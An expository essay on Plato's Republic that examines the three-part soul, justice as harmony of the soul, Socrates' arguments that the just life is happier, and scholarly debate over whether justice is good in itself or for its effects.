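One might also worry that the argument produces too many parts. Someone who wants both champagne and a martini, but can have only one, feels torn, and it would be silly to give her soul a part for each drink. The principle doesn't require this, because she wants two different things and isn't both drawn to and repelled by the same thing at once. Even so, some scholars suspect that appetite contains enough real conflict to need dividing further.

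Socrates introduces the third part of the soul with a story (439e–440a). Leontius was walking up from Piraeus when he noticed some corpses near the public executioner. He wanted to look at them but was also disgusted with himself, and for a while he resisted and covered his face. Finally the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, telling them to take their fill of the lovely sight. Since Leontius was angry with his own desire, Socrates infers that anger is not a kind of appetite. He calls the part that gets angry *spirit*.

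Socrates must also show that spirit differs from reason. He and Glaucon point out that small children are full of anger long before they can reason, and animals get angry too. Socrates adds a line from Homer's *Odyssey* in which Odysseus strikes his chest and rebukes his own heart. These examples show that anger can exist without reasoning and can conflict with it, but not that every adult's shame or indignation comes from a separate source. Leontius might simply have judged his desire disgraceful and felt bad about it. The case for a third part is therefore weaker than the case for the first two.

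### What each part wants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates gives all three parts of the soul beliefs, emotions and desires, and the parts differ mainly in what they aim at. Appetite wants food, drink, sex and other bodily satisfactions, and comes to want money because money buys them. Spirit wants honour, victory and the respect of others. Reason wants to know the truth and to get what is really good for the whole soul, rather than what only looks good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* sums up the work of the three parts as thinking, feeling emotions and pursuing bodily desires, which is a useful first sketch but suggests that reason has no desires and appetite has no beliefs.

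It is hard to say how literally to take Socrates' talk of soul-parts that agree with or obey one another. Price (2009), in *Are Plato's soul-parts psychological subjects?*, distinguishes a strong reading, on which the parts have mental states much as a person does, from a weaker one, on which they are aspects of ourselves identified by characteristic states and dispositions. The strong reading makes better sense of Socrates' language, but it makes it less clear why a human being is one person rather than three. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, replies that Socrates never denies the soul's unity, since he thinks the soul is both many things and one.

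Plato's definition of moderation raises a further difficulty. It requires appetite to agree that reason should rule, but a mere urge to drink can't agree to anything. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that appetite can reason about means and ends. If he is right, it is easier to see how appetite could accept guidance. If appetite is only a set of urges, its agreement could instead mean that a moderate person's desires have grown to fit their judgement. Plato's account of justice probably works on either reading.

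### The four virtues in a person

With the three parts in place, Socrates carries his definitions over from the city to the individual (441c–442d).

| | In the city | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Wisdom** | The rulers know what is good for the whole city | Reason knows what is good for each part and for the whole soul |
| **Courage** | The soldiers keep their beliefs about what to fear | Spirit keeps to reason's judgement about what to fear, in pain and in pleasure |
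| **Moderation** | The classes agree about who should rule | The three parts agree that reason should rule |
| **Justice** | Each class does its own work | Each part does its own work |

In a just soul, each part does its own work, and this brings the other three virtues with it. Reason's work is to look after and rule the whole soul, which it can do well only if it knows what is good for the soul, and that knowledge is wisdom. Spirit's work is to support reason's decisions when they become frightening or unpleasant to carry out, which takes courage. If appetite and spirit both keep to their own work, neither disputes reason's right to rule, so the person is moderate.

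Plato's account may imply that just people have all four virtues and unjust people have none. A timid man with feeble desires who has never thought about how to live may seem moderate, because nothing in him rebels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he isn't, because moderation requires the parts of the soul to agree that reason should rule, and his reason has no developed view for them to agree with. Similarly, Plato allows that a soldier who clings to correct beliefs from his education has the courage of a citizen (430c), but full courage seems to require knowledge.

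Justice and moderation are close, and Shorey thinks it idle to ask whether Plato can separate them completely. They differ at least in emphasis. A crew can agree that the captain should command while the captain neglects to plot a course. Similarly, the parts of a moderate soul agree on which of them should rule, but the soul is just only if they act on that agreement.

### Tuning and health

At 443c–444a Socrates says that the division of labour between cobblers and carpenters was only an image of justice. Justice itself concerns what a person does within himself. A just man doesn't let the parts of his soul do one another's work. He brings them into harmony, like the lowest, highest and middle notes of a scale and any notes in between, and becomes one man instead of many. He turns to making money, caring for his body, or engaging in politics or private business only after he has done this.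 In all of these he calls an action just if it preserves or helps to produce this harmony, and unjust if it tends to destroy it.

The Greek word *harmonia* originally meant a fitting together, and Greek speakers used it for joints between planks as well as for the tuning of a lyre. A tuned lyre still has low and high strings, but they are in the right relation to one another. Similarly, a just person still gets hungry and enjoys praise, because Plato asks only that appetite not run their whole life. He also mentions notes in between, which suggests that he wasn't committed to exactly three parts of the soul.

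According to Shorey's notes, Aristotle cited calling moderation a harmony as an example of a faulty definition, because it rests on a metaphor. The complaint has some force. A musician can hear when a lyre is out of tune, but we can't learn from the comparison what counts as being in tune for a soul. Plato has to supply that standard separately, by saying what reason must know.

He then compares justice with health (444c–e). Doctors make a body healthy by putting its elements into their natural relations of ruling and being ruled. Justice is produced by doing the same for the parts of the soul, so virtue is the soul's health, beauty and good condition. Just actions produce justice as healthy habits produce health. Glaucon decides that the original question has become ridiculous (445a–b). People think life unbearable when their body is ruined, even if they have every kind of food and drink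 and all the wealth and power they could want. Glaucon concludes that life can't be worth living when the soul, the very thing by which we live, is ruined.

If the comparison between justice and health holds, it gives the brothers much of what they asked for. Glaucon had put health among the goods that people want both for themselves and for their results, and health benefits people whether or not anyone else notices it. But Socrates needs more support for the comparison. We have evidence about how hearts and lungs work that doesn't depend on anyone's views about how to live, while he offers no such evidence here that reason *naturally* rules. Glaucon also exaggerates when he says that life isn't worth living with a ruined body, because many people with serious illnesses find their lives well worth living. Socrates himself doesn't treat the matter as settled, and he later offers longer arguments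 that the just are happier.

### A bag of gold

Socrates checks his definition against ordinary ideas of justice by asking whether a man with a well-ordered soul would embezzle gold or silver left with him for safekeeping (442e–443a). Glaucon says nobody would be less likely to. Suppose a friend leaves a bag of gold with a man and then dies abroad. There was no witness, and the heirs have never heard of the gold.

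In a divided soul, the man's appetite wants what the gold would buy, his reason judges that he should hand it over, and his spirit is ashamed that he is hesitating at all. He may give in to his appetite, as Leontius did, and despise himself for keeping the gold, or he may hand it over resentfully. Book 8 of *The Republic* describes a money-lover who is honest in everyday business because he is afraid of losing what he owns. He holds his bad desires down by force, without persuading them or taming them by reason, and they show when he becomes the guardian of an orphan and can steal safely. Socrates calls him two men, not one. His better desires usually win, which makes him more respectable than most people, but he lacks the virtue of a harmonious soul.

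Suppose a man with a harmonious soul is holding a friend's gold. His reason knows what money is good for and sees that keeping the gold would do him no good. His spirit would be ashamed to betray a friend. His appetite still enjoys what money buys, but he has trained it to be satisfied with enough, so the gold hardly tempts him and he returns it without a struggle.

A man with a harmonious soul returns deposited gold to the owner's heirs, but so does a divided man who manages to control himself. For Plato, the two men differ in the state of their souls. Whether harmony really ensures that people return deposits is a separate question, since Glaucon simply agrees that it does.

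### A quiet soul can still be unjust

Another man keeps the gold without inner conflict, prepares a story in case the heirs ask, and is proud of his cleverness. His reason, spirit and appetite cooperate. If harmony were only the absence of conflict, he would be as just as the man who gives the gold back.

Plato describes something close to this in Book 8. When a young man devotes his life to money, he sets appetite on a throne and makes reason and spirit sit on the ground at either side. He lets reason think only about how to make more money, and lets spirit admire only riches and the rich. This arrangement might be peaceful for a time. The "democratic" man in the same book keeps the peace by giving each desire its turn. One day he drinks and listens to the flute, the next he drinks only water and tries to lose weight, and later he dabbles in politics or philosophy. He treats all his pleasures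 as equals and calls his life free and happy.

Neither man is just by Plato's definition, because harmony also requires reason to rule with knowledge of what is good for each part and for the whole (442c). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* describes the goodness of courage, moderation and justice as depending entirely on the intellectual part of the soul. Plato prefers this part because it alone looks after the others. Appetite wants its own satisfaction and never has enough, so when it rules, it uses reason and spirit as servants and neglects their needs. When reason rules wisely, it provides for the other parts, for example by making sure that the person eats.

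This makes justice very demanding. In Books 5 to 7 Socrates adds that only philosophers have the necessary knowledge, so most people can at best approximate justice.

### Why unity should be good

This account rests on the idea that a thing is better the more unified it is. Socrates relies on this idea in Book 1 when he says that an unjust man can't act because he is "not at unity with himself" (352a). In Book 4 he says that most cities don't deserve the name, since each contains a city of the rich at war with a city of the poor. In Book 5 he says that nothing is worse for a city than what divides it, and nothing is better than what unites it (462a–b). He compares the best city to a body, in which the whole person feels the pain when a finger is hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Socrates takes goodness itself to be unity. On this interpretation, the philosophers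 who come to understand goodness will see that the unity of their own souls makes them good.

Someone who is badly enough divided can't carry out any plan. Leontius, fighting with himself at the roadside, can neither look at the bodies nor walk on. This shows that unity is useful for whatever one is trying to do, not that it is good in itself. A united gang robs more houses than a quarrelling one, but its unity doesn't make it morally better. Shorey's notes report a similar objection from Aristotle, who thought that the lawsuits and quarrels Plato blamed on disunity came from wickedness.

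The same problem arises for Korsgaard's modern theory, which combines Plato's ethics with Kant's. She argues that people act by making themselves into unified agents. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* objects that her account leaves no room for evil actions or evil people. If being unified made someone good, nobody could be both wholehearted and wicked, yet some people in history seem to have been both.

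Plato could answer that such people only look unified and that their desires conflict, but this claim about wicked people needs evidence. He could instead say that a soul is truly unified only if wise reason rules it. The wicked would then lack unity by definition, but wisdom would distinguish the man who returns the gold from the man who contentedly keeps it, and Plato would still have to explain why being ruled by wisdom is good for a person.

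## Plato's arguments that the just life is happier

At the end of Book 1, before he has said what justice is, Socrates first tries to show that just people are happier. In Book 4 he defines justice as harmony, and he and Glaucon then compare it with health. In Book 9 he adds three arguments that he calls proofs. They vary a lot in quality, and they aren't all arguments for the same conclusion.

### The function argument

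A pruning knife trims vines better than any other tool, and only eyes can see. Socrates calls this kind of work a thing's function. McAleer sets out the argument that follows (352d–354a) roughly like this:

1. A thing's virtue enables it to perform its function well.
2. Living is a function of the soul.
3. Justice is the soul's virtue, and injustice is its vice.
4. So a just person lives well and an unjust person lives badly. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
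5. Living well is happiness, and living badly is unhappiness.
6. So the just person is happy and the unjust person is unhappy. (From 4 and 5.)

Thrasymachus has already denied step 3, and Socrates defends it poorly. Socrates claims that experts try to outdo only non-experts, whereas ignorant people try to outdo everyone. He argues that since just people try to outdo only the unjust, they resemble experts and so must be wise and good. His claim about experts might be true of tuning a lyre, where there is one right result, but as McAleer points out, lyre players want to play better than other lyre players.

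Even if we accept step 3, "living well" seems to change meaning. In step 4 it means doing the soul's work competently, which for Socrates includes managing and deliberating. In step 5 it means having a life that is good for the person living it. A sharp knife cuts well, but cutting well doesn't benefit the knife. People may differ from knives in this respect, but the argument doesn't explain why.

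The conclusion is also stronger than anything Glaucon and Adeimantus later ask for. It makes justice sufficient for happiness, so every just person is happy whatever else happens. The brothers want to hear only that the just are always happier than the unjust. Suppose a life counts as happy if it scores at least 50. If Glaucon's just man on the rack scores 5 and the luckiest unjust man scores 3, the just man is happier than the unjust man, but he isn't happy.

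Showing that justice is sufficient for happiness would not answer Glaucon either, because a lucky tyrant could still be happier than a just person. In Book 1 Socrates avoids this problem only because he also concludes that all unjust people are miserable.

It isn't clear whether Plato still believes after Book 1 that justice is sufficient for happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he might still identify happiness with acting justly but accept that some circumstances prevent a just person from acting at all. McAleer thinks Plato makes justice necessary for happiness but not sufficient, because nobody can be fully happy in a badly governed city. So it seems fair to judge the later arguments by the weaker claim.

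### A ruined body and a ruined soul

Glaucon's comparison with health (445a–b) can be written as a short argument:

1. Life is not worth living with a ruined body, however rich and powerful one is.
2. The soul matters even more than the body, because it is the thing by which we live.
3. Injustice ruins the soul.
4. So life is not worth living for an unjust person.

The first premise is an exaggeration, but Socrates could still use a milder version, that bad health makes life much worse. The second premise has the same ambiguity as the function argument. If it means that the soul keeps us alive, then a person with a ruined soul should be dead, but many unjust people are alive. If it means that the soul is what we live *well* by, it assumes much of what Socrates has to prove.

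The third premise is the weakest, and Socrates gives a reason to doubt it in Book 10. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues there that the soul is immortal because disease can destroy a body, but injustice and the other vices don't destroy a soul. So injustice can't ruin a soul the way a fatal illness ruins a body. It might be more like a chronic condition, but some chronic conditions are mild. To establish how bad injustice is for the soul, Socrates needs to look more closely at unjust souls, which he does in Books 8 and 9.

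### The tyrant

The worst character in those books is the tyrannical man, who does awake what other people do only in dreams. Plato compares the man's ruling passion to a monstrous winged drone that drives out every belief or desire that could still make him feel shame. The man spends his income on feasts and lovers, borrows more, robs his parents, and then burgles houses and plunders temples. He never has a friend, because he is always either someone's master or someone's slave.

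Socrates says that the right judge of such a life is somebody who has lived in a tyrant's house and isn't dazzled by the pomp. Shorey's notes suggest that Plato had himself in mind, since he knew Dionysius I, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily. The judge finds the tyrannical man enslaved, needy, afraid and full of regret, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arranges these complaints in a logical order:

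1. An appetite without limits rules the tyrannical man, so he wants whatever happens to catch his attention.
2. He can't satisfy all these desires, because some are too difficult and others get in one another's way.
3. So he feels poor, regrets what he has failed to get and fears that he will fail again.
4. Nobody who lives with constant frustration, regret and fear is happy.

The rest of the argument is fairly convincing if we accept the first step. One might doubt the third step, because regret requires memory and fear requires foresight, and a sufficiently reckless man might forget each disappointment when the next desire came along. But he would still be frustrated most of the time.

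Socrates then claims that a tyrannical man is even worse off if he has the bad luck to become an actual tyrant. He asks Glaucon to imagine a rich man with fifty slaves, who doesn't fear them because the whole city would come to his aid. A god then carries him, his family and his slaves off to a deserted place, where he is so terrified of the slaves that he has to flatter some of them and set them free. If the god also surrounds him with neighbours who punish anyone for owning another person, his position is hopeless. According to Socrates, a tyrant always lives like this, hiding in his house and envying the citizens who can travel abroad to see a festival.

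This argument is a good answer to Thrasymachus, who thought that tyrants were the happiest people. It is a weaker answer to Glaucon, because the slave-owner fears what other people will do to him, and a man with the ring of Gyges or a perfect reputation for justice would have much less to fear. Yet when Glaucon ranks the five characters, with the philosophical "king" happiest and the tyrant most miserable, Socrates proposes to announce that the ranking holds whether or not gods and men know what the person is like (580c). Only the part of the argument about insatiable desire supports that claim.

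### A cheat who knows when to stop

The man who cheats on a single contract and retires to the country has modest desires and has satisfied them. The argument about the tyrant doesn't seem to apply to him, since its first step is false of him. McAleer has the same worry about Hume's sensible knave, and suspects that the philosopher wins so easily only because his opponent is in such bad shape.

Socrates could reply that anyone who isn't a philosopher either has a divided soul or lets spirit or appetite rule. A divided soul does make it harder to do what one wants. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that a person who consistently pursues money or honour could escape regret and fear altogether, given the right upbringing and an orderly society. The philosopher is still more secure. A merchant whose ship sinks loses his profit, whereas a person who wants to act as well as the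 situation allows can usually still do so. This security is an advantage, but it doesn't make the philosopher's life better than the merchant's as long as the merchant stays lucky.

McAleer warns that cases like those of Bernard Madoff and the cyclist Lance Armstrong cannot show that cheats usually get caught, since nobody can list the cheats who remain undiscovered. How happy honest people are is partly a question for psychologists, who have since studied it.

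A deeper problem with the argument is that it treats a life without regret, frustration or fear as the goal. The easiest way to get such a life is to want very little. Someone who cares only about crossword puzzles will seldom be disappointed. A woman who loves her children will be afraid whenever they are ill and heartbroken if one dies, but few people would conclude that she should have loved them less.

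The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection more precise. One could accept that every human life contains loss and still aim for as little of it as possible. The critic therefore has to show that aiming for security makes people give up desires they ought to keep. The mother seems to be such a case. If so, Socrates must show that the philosopher's desires are worth having, not just that she can satisfy them. This may be why he goes on to offer two more arguments, both about pleasure.

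### The lover of wisdom as judge

Each part of the soul has its own pleasures, and people differ in which part rules them. Socrates therefore distinguishes lovers of wisdom, of honour and of gain (580d–583a). Each of them will say that his own life is the pleasantest. A money-lover thinks learning worthless unless it pays, and an honour-lover thinks that making money is vulgar. Socrates settles the dispute as follows:

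1. The best judge of which life is pleasantest is the person with the most experience, intelligence and skill in argument.
2. The lover of wisdom has the most of all three.
3. The lover of wisdom judges that his own life is the pleasantest.
4. So his life is the pleasantest.

Socrates argues that everyone has experienced the pleasures of gain since childhood, and that successful people of all three kinds receive honour, but that only the lover of wisdom knows what it is like to understand reality. McAleer doubts the point about honour, because Socrates admits in Book 6 that most people think philosophers vicious or useless. He also objects that investment bankers and plumbers enjoy solving difficult problems, so philosophers are not the only people who experience intellectual pleasure.

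Another common objection is that the philosopher has never lived as an adult devoted to money, so he doesn't know what that life is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that he needs only to know more about the money-lover's pleasures than the money-lover knows about the philosopher's. This is reasonable if a pleasure feels the same to everyone who has it. But a person who never cared much for money may have got little pleasure from it because he didn't care, in which case he can learn little from his childhood experience about what a keen trader feels when a deal succeeds.

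This makes step 1 the weakest. Socrates says explicitly that the dispute is about which life is more pleasant, not which is finer or better (581e). Someone who has tried both chess and sailing and thought carefully about them can say which he enjoys more, but it doesn't follow that everyone else would enjoy the same one more, or that those who disagree are mistaken. Even if the judge is right, he hasn't said how much more pleasant his life is, or why, so someone might accept his verdict and still think the difference too small to justify years of studying mathematics.

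### Relief and real pleasure

Socrates calls his last proof the "greatest and most decisive" defeat for the unjust man (583b). *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9* asks what standard he uses to rank it above the other two. One likely answer is that here he tries to explain the philosopher's preference, which he only reported in the previous argument.

Socrates first gets Glaucon to agree that there is a neutral state of calm between pleasure and pain. He then points to sick people, who say that nothing is sweeter than being well, although they hadn't noticed this before they fell ill. People mistake the calm for pleasure when they come out of pain, and for pain when their pleasure ends. The calm can't be both, so at least one of these impressions is an illusion. Similarly, a climber who has only been at the bottom and the middle of a mountain might think that the middle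 was the top.

Some pleasures don't depend on relief. Socrates' example is a pleasant smell, which can arrive without any earlier discomfort and leaves none when it stops. But he says that most bodily pleasures, including the most intense, are forms of relief, as when eating relieves hunger.

Plato's claim that relief from pain only seems like pleasure is plausible for the first day after flu, but less so for food. If a doctor could remove a patient's hunger with an injection, the patient would be as free from discomfort as after a good dinner, but would miss the pleasure of eating it. So eating offers more than relief. The philosopher's pleasures don't look completely pure either, since not understanding something can be painful, as when someone is stuck on a proof for months.

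The second half of the argument (585a–587a) relies on Plato's theory of Forms, the unchanging natures, such as beauty itself, that philosophers try to understand. McAleer's reconstruction, slightly shortened, is:

1. What is more real fills us more.
2. What fills us more is more pleasant, if it suits our nature.
3. The Forms, which reason grasps, are more real than the things that appetite and spirit pursue.
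4. So reason's pleasures are greater than those of appetite and spirit. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. The just person's characteristic pleasures are those of reason, and the unjust person's are those of appetite.
6. So the just life is more pleasant. (From 4 and 5.)

McAleer accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks the argument fails at step 3, because Plato hasn't given good enough reasons to believe in the Forms. Somebody who thinks doughnuts are more real than the Form of the doughnut could use the first two steps to argue that eating is more pleasant than philosophy. Step 1 also looks doubtful. Someone can forget a truth of geometry a week after learning it, even if the truth itself lasts forever, so it isn't obvious that a permanent object fills anyone permanently.

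Most people will also object that sex is more pleasant than geometry. McAleer draws on the philosopher Jessica Moss to reply that bodily pleasures might only seem greater, even to someone who knew they weren't. In the same way, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. But we can't measure pleasures as we can lines, and how a pleasure feels is usually our best evidence of how great it is.

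### Seven hundred and twenty-nine times

Socrates goes on to calculate how much pleasanter the king's life is than the tyrant's (587b–e). He counts inclusively, so the tyrant is third from the money-loving "oligarchic" man, with the democratic man between them. The oligarchic man is third from the king, with the honour-lover between them. Three times three is nine. Socrates calls this a plane number, like the area of a square with sides of three, and then raises it to the third power:

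9 × 9 × 9 = 729

Socrates calculates that the king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant. In Jowett's translation of *The Republic*, Glaucon exclaims "What a wonderful calculation!" and Socrates insists it is true. He adds that the number suits human life, presumably because a year has about 729 days and nights combined.

The method is odd. It counts the oligarchic man twice. If we count each character once, the tyrant is fifth, which would give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Socrates doesn't explain why he multiplies the two threes, or why he then cubes the result. It is also unclear what the ratio could mean, because the tyrant's life is painful on the whole, and multiplying a painful life by 729 only makes it more painful.

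McAleer takes the calculation as a not especially funny joke, meant to convey that the contest isn't close. *Good-makers and good-takers*, a set of texts on the English philosopher Bernard Williams's reading of Plato, prints it beside the announcement of the verdict under the heading "A prizegiving?" That placement seems about right, since the calculation gives the winner's margin, which belongs with the verdict and adds nothing to the proof.

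### Pleasure as a sign of happiness

Socrates presents both arguments about pleasure as proofs that the just are happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that for this he needs to assume only that pleasure is a mark of happiness, not that happiness is pleasure. A steady pulse, for example, is a mark of good health but isn't health itself. A patient who took drugs just to steady his pulse might damage his health, and a person who pursued pleasure directly might similarly miss happiness.

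This also explains why Socrates argues indirectly. If he thinks that happiness consists in acting justly, he can't simply say so to people who doubt that justice is worth having. He can instead appeal to signs of happiness they already accept, such as enjoyment and freedom from fear, and try to show that just people have them.

But both sides have to mean the same thing by the signs of happiness. The doubters agree that happy people enjoy themselves, and by that they mean ordinary enjoyment. When the retired cheat says he enjoys his wine and his garden, Socrates has to answer that most of this isn't true pleasure. The doubters never agreed that true pleasure, in this special sense, was a sign of happiness, so they could reasonably take back their agreement.

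### The comparison that Glaucon asked for

Glaucon asks Socrates to compare a just man who has lost everything, including his reputation, with an unjust man who has every advantage. Socrates instead compares the best soul with the worst and says almost nothing about the just man's bad luck. Suppose that, depending on luck, a just person's happiness ranges from 20 to 100 and an unjust person's from minus 50 to 30. Socrates compares 100 with minus 50, but Glaucon asked him to compare 20 with 30, where the unjust person is happier.

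To close the gap, Socrates would have to show that the worst just life is better than the best unjust one. He could try to raise the 20, but his own arguments help him little. A man on the rack can't study, and the pain would probably end any pleasure he takes in understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that extreme deprivation could even destroy a philosopher's capacity to do what is best.

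Lowering the 30 is more promising. The story of the slave-owner helps, since it makes power a misfortune for the man who has it. So does Socrates' image, after the three proofs, of the soul as a small human being, a lion and a many-headed beast, all inside a human skin (588b–590d). To say that injustice benefits us is to say that we should feed the beast and starve the human being. Nobody would sell a son or daughter into slavery to cruel men for any amount of gold, so it makes no sense to enslave the best part of oneself for money.

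McAleer finds this argument more persuasive than the proof about true pleasure, partly because it doesn't need the Forms. If it is right, no amount of good luck can make up for injustice. But like the portrait of the tyrant, it works best against people whose appetites have taken over completely. The man who cheated on one contract may have given in to his appetites for an afternoon and controlled them ever since. Socrates would have to show that this afternoon harmed him more than the rack harms a just man, and Book 9 doesn't come close to showing this.

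## Whether harmony is justice itself or one of its effects

In Book 9 Socrates praises the just life for its pleasures and its freedom from fear and regret, which look like effects of being just. But Glaucon had asked him to show that justice is good because of itself, and not only because of what arises from it. If justice is good because it produces harmony, and harmony is good because it produces pleasure and calm, Socrates seems to have recommended justice as a means. Whether he has depends on how his account relates justice, harmony and happiness, and on what he and Glaucon meant by "because of itself".

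### Just acts, justice and happiness

Just acts help produce justice in the soul, as healthy habits help produce health (444c–d). In Book 7 Socrates adds that most virtues of the soul are like those of the body, because they aren't there at first and come with habit and practice (518d–e). The relation between just acts and a just soul is ordinary cause and effect, so a just act can be a means to a just soul.

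Harmony in the soul also causes just acts. A man with a harmonious soul returns a friend's gold because each part of his soul does its own work (443b). Harmony and just acts can each cause the other without circularity, just as running makes people fit and fit people run more easily. Vlastos, in *Platonic Studies*, stresses that Plato is thinking of a condition of the soul that expresses itself in just acts, not of the acts themselves. Payne (2011), in *Justice as Self-Transmitting Power and Just Acts in Republic 4*, argues that just people also pass their justice on to their city by acting for the good of others.

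The brothers are asking about justice as a condition of the soul. Glaucon asks what power it has when it is in the soul (358b), and Adeimantus asks what it does to the person who has it (367b). So even if returning the gold is partly a means to harmony, it doesn't follow that harmony is a means to anything else.

Socrates says that to produce justice is to put the parts of the soul into their natural relations of ruling and being ruled (444d). On this description, justice is the harmonious arrangement itself. But he also calls justice a *dunamis*, a power or capacity. In the city, it enables the other virtues to arise and keeps them in existence (433b–c), and he later speaks of the power that produces just men and just cities (443b). In Book 5, he explains that a power has no colour or shape, so he can identify it only by what it is directed at and what it accomplishes (477c–d, reprinted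 in *Good-makers and good-takers*). The philosopher Merrick Anderson, who wrote *What are the Wages of Justice?*, concludes that justice actively orders the three parts of the soul into a unified whole, which would make harmony an effect of justice.

These two descriptions may be compatible. When every singer in a choir sings the right part, the chord consists of their singing and isn't a later effect of it. But their singing also has effects, since the altos find it easier to stay in tune if the basses do. Similarly, the harmony of a just soul consists in each part doing its own work, which also helps the soul stay harmonious. Harmony is therefore best understood as justice itself, although justice also helps it last.

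The relation between harmony and happiness is the least clear. Socrates might think that being just is the same as being happy, part of being happy, or a cause of happiness. The function argument in Book 1 comes close to the first view, since it equates living justly with living well and living well with happiness (353e–354a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Socrates still accepts this, he doesn't have to show that justice *brings about* happiness. He can show at the same time that justice is good by itself and that just people are happier.

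No passage in the *Republic* explicitly makes justice a part of happiness. The causal view has more evidence. Both brothers ask what justice does, and Adeimantus compares it with sight and health, which he calls "fruitful by their own nature" (367d, translated in Fossati 2022, *Socrates' defence of justice in the Republic*). Book 9 describes pleasures that the just enjoy and miseries that tyrants suffer. But if the causal view is right, "good because of itself" can't mean "good apart from all effects", as many readers have assumed.

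### If no effects count

J. D. Mabbott defended the traditional interpretation in 1937. He held that Socrates must first show that justice is good in itself, and that for this purpose "all consequences must be eliminated". Christopher Kirwan and Terence Irwin later defended versions of it, and Anderson considers it the leading interpretation. It makes Glaucon's classification easy to understand, because on this reading joy has final value, exercise has instrumental value, and health has both.

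The interpretation has to explain how Socrates can ignore all the effects of justice but still show that just people are happier. Irwin answers that justice is the *dominant component* of happiness. Suppose a perfectly happy life scores 100, with 60 points coming from justice and 40 from everything else. A just man who has lost everything else scores 60, while the luckiest unjust man scores only 40. This assumes that misfortune removes only the other 40 points, which is doubtful for a man being tortured. Justice would then be good as a constituent of happiness and always better than injustice, so Socrates would have met both of the brothers' demands.

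This attractive theory may not be Plato's. Several scholars have noticed that Socrates never calls justice a component of happiness, though on Irwin's interpretation that is mainly what he has to prove. Anderson adds that Socrates freely appeals to the effects of justice and injustice when he defends justice. For example, he says that people whose souls are in order defend themselves better against outside enemies (442b). He also counts the tyrannical man's regret against injustice itself, though the regret comes some time after the unjust act.

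Mabbott's side can reasonably reply that Socrates may mention pleasure and regret only as signs of how well someone's life is going, not as what makes justice good. This works fairly well for the arguments about pleasure but is less convincing for the argument about the tyrant, because Socrates seems to think that constant fear and regret are themselves a large part of what is wrong with the tyrant's life.

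### If some effects count

On the opposite interpretation, which is just as old, Socrates may legitimately use some effects of justice to show that it is good because of itself. Foster (1937) gave an early version in *A Mistake of Plato's in the Republic*, published in the same volume of *Mind* as Mabbott's article. It is difficult to say which effects Socrates may use, and later scholars have disagreed.

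Nicholas White developed the idea in 1979 and 1984. On Anderson's tentative reading, White distinguishes what a thing causes by itself from what it causes only with help. Fire always gives off heat, but a spark starts a campfire only if there is dry wood and enough air. On this view, justice always puts the soul in order, but it brings a man high office only if voters notice it and care. Anderson isn't confident that this is exactly what White meant, since White devoted just one paragraph to "the things that arise from" justice.

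Heinaman (2002) argues in *Plato's Division of Goods in the Republic* that some of the effects of justice, along with features that aren't effects, help to explain why it is good in itself. On his account, justice is good for its consequences only because of the reputation for justice and whatever follows from that reputation.

In a 2011 article on Glaucon's classification, Andrew Payne proposed a different test. He thought Socrates could appeal to "criterial" benefits, which provide a standard for judging whether something is a good example of its kind. Cutting well, for example, is a criterial benefit of a kitchen knife. A knife might also be worth a lot of money because a famous cook once owned it, but Payne would call this a "fringe" benefit because it doesn't make the knife any better as a knife. On this test, Socrates may mention the criterial benefits of justice and any benefit that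 consists in the just activity of the soul, but not fringe benefits such as a good marriage.

This test makes sense for tools, but it is harder to apply to justice. Someone who doubts that justice benefits the just person could say that the standard for justice is how well it makes people treat one another. Justice could then meet its standard by benefiting other people, as a knife does by cutting well for the cook. Payne would have to show that the standard includes a benefit to the just person, which is close to what Socrates is trying to prove.

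### The wages of justice

Anderson agrees with Heinaman about justice and extends the idea to all goods. He says that when Glaucon calls something good because of what arises from it, Glaucon always means benefits that depend on recognition by other people or by gods. Any other benefit can count towards the thing's being good because of itself.

His best evidence comes from Book 10. Socrates says that he has shown justice to be the best thing for the soul without praising its "wages" or reputation, and asks permission to give the wages back (612a–c). He then describes three kinds (612e–616b):

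- *From the gods, during life.* The gods notice who is just and love them, so that even poverty and illness turn out well for them in the end (613a).
- *From other people, during life.* Clever unjust people are like runners who sprint away from the start and finish exhausted, while just people last the course and win the prize. They end up holding office and marrying into whatever families they like, which are the rewards Glaucon had given to the successful unjust man (613b–e).
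- *From the gods, after death.* In the story of Er, a soldier who returns from the dead, judges examine each soul. The just carry the judgement on their chests and enjoy a thousand years of happiness. The unjust carry signs of what they did on their backs and suffer for a thousand years.

All three depend on someone noticing that the person is just, and Socrates himself says that justice gets them through reputation (612d). Anderson also points to five places where the speakers set the terms of the argument or look back at them. In four of them, Socrates or Adeimantus asks about justice and injustice regardless of whether gods or humans notice them (367e, 427d, 444e–445a, 580c). In the fifth, Socrates recalls having allowed the just man to seem unjust and the unjust man to seem just (612c–d). Nobody in these passages asks Socrates to leave out the effects of justice on the soul.

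The list in Book 10 proves less than it might seem to, because it shows only what Socrates had agreed to leave out, not whether justice has other effects. He compares the arrangement to a loan in which the brothers borrowed the just man's reputation, and he now asks them to return it along with what follows from it. The five passages are stronger evidence. If Socrates had also agreed to leave out the inner effects of justice, he would have broken the agreement repeatedly in Books 4 and 9, yet neither brother complains.

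Anderson has a historical explanation for why Plato would draw the line at recognition. Before Plato, the Athenian writer Antiphon advised people to break the law when there were no witnesses, while defenders of justice such as Prodicus mostly promised honour and lasting fame. Plato's contemporary Isocrates was still telling readers that just people get more than others from both gods and humans. These defenders appealed to what a person could gain in public, and Adeimantus said nobody had yet provided a defence of justice that worked even in secret.

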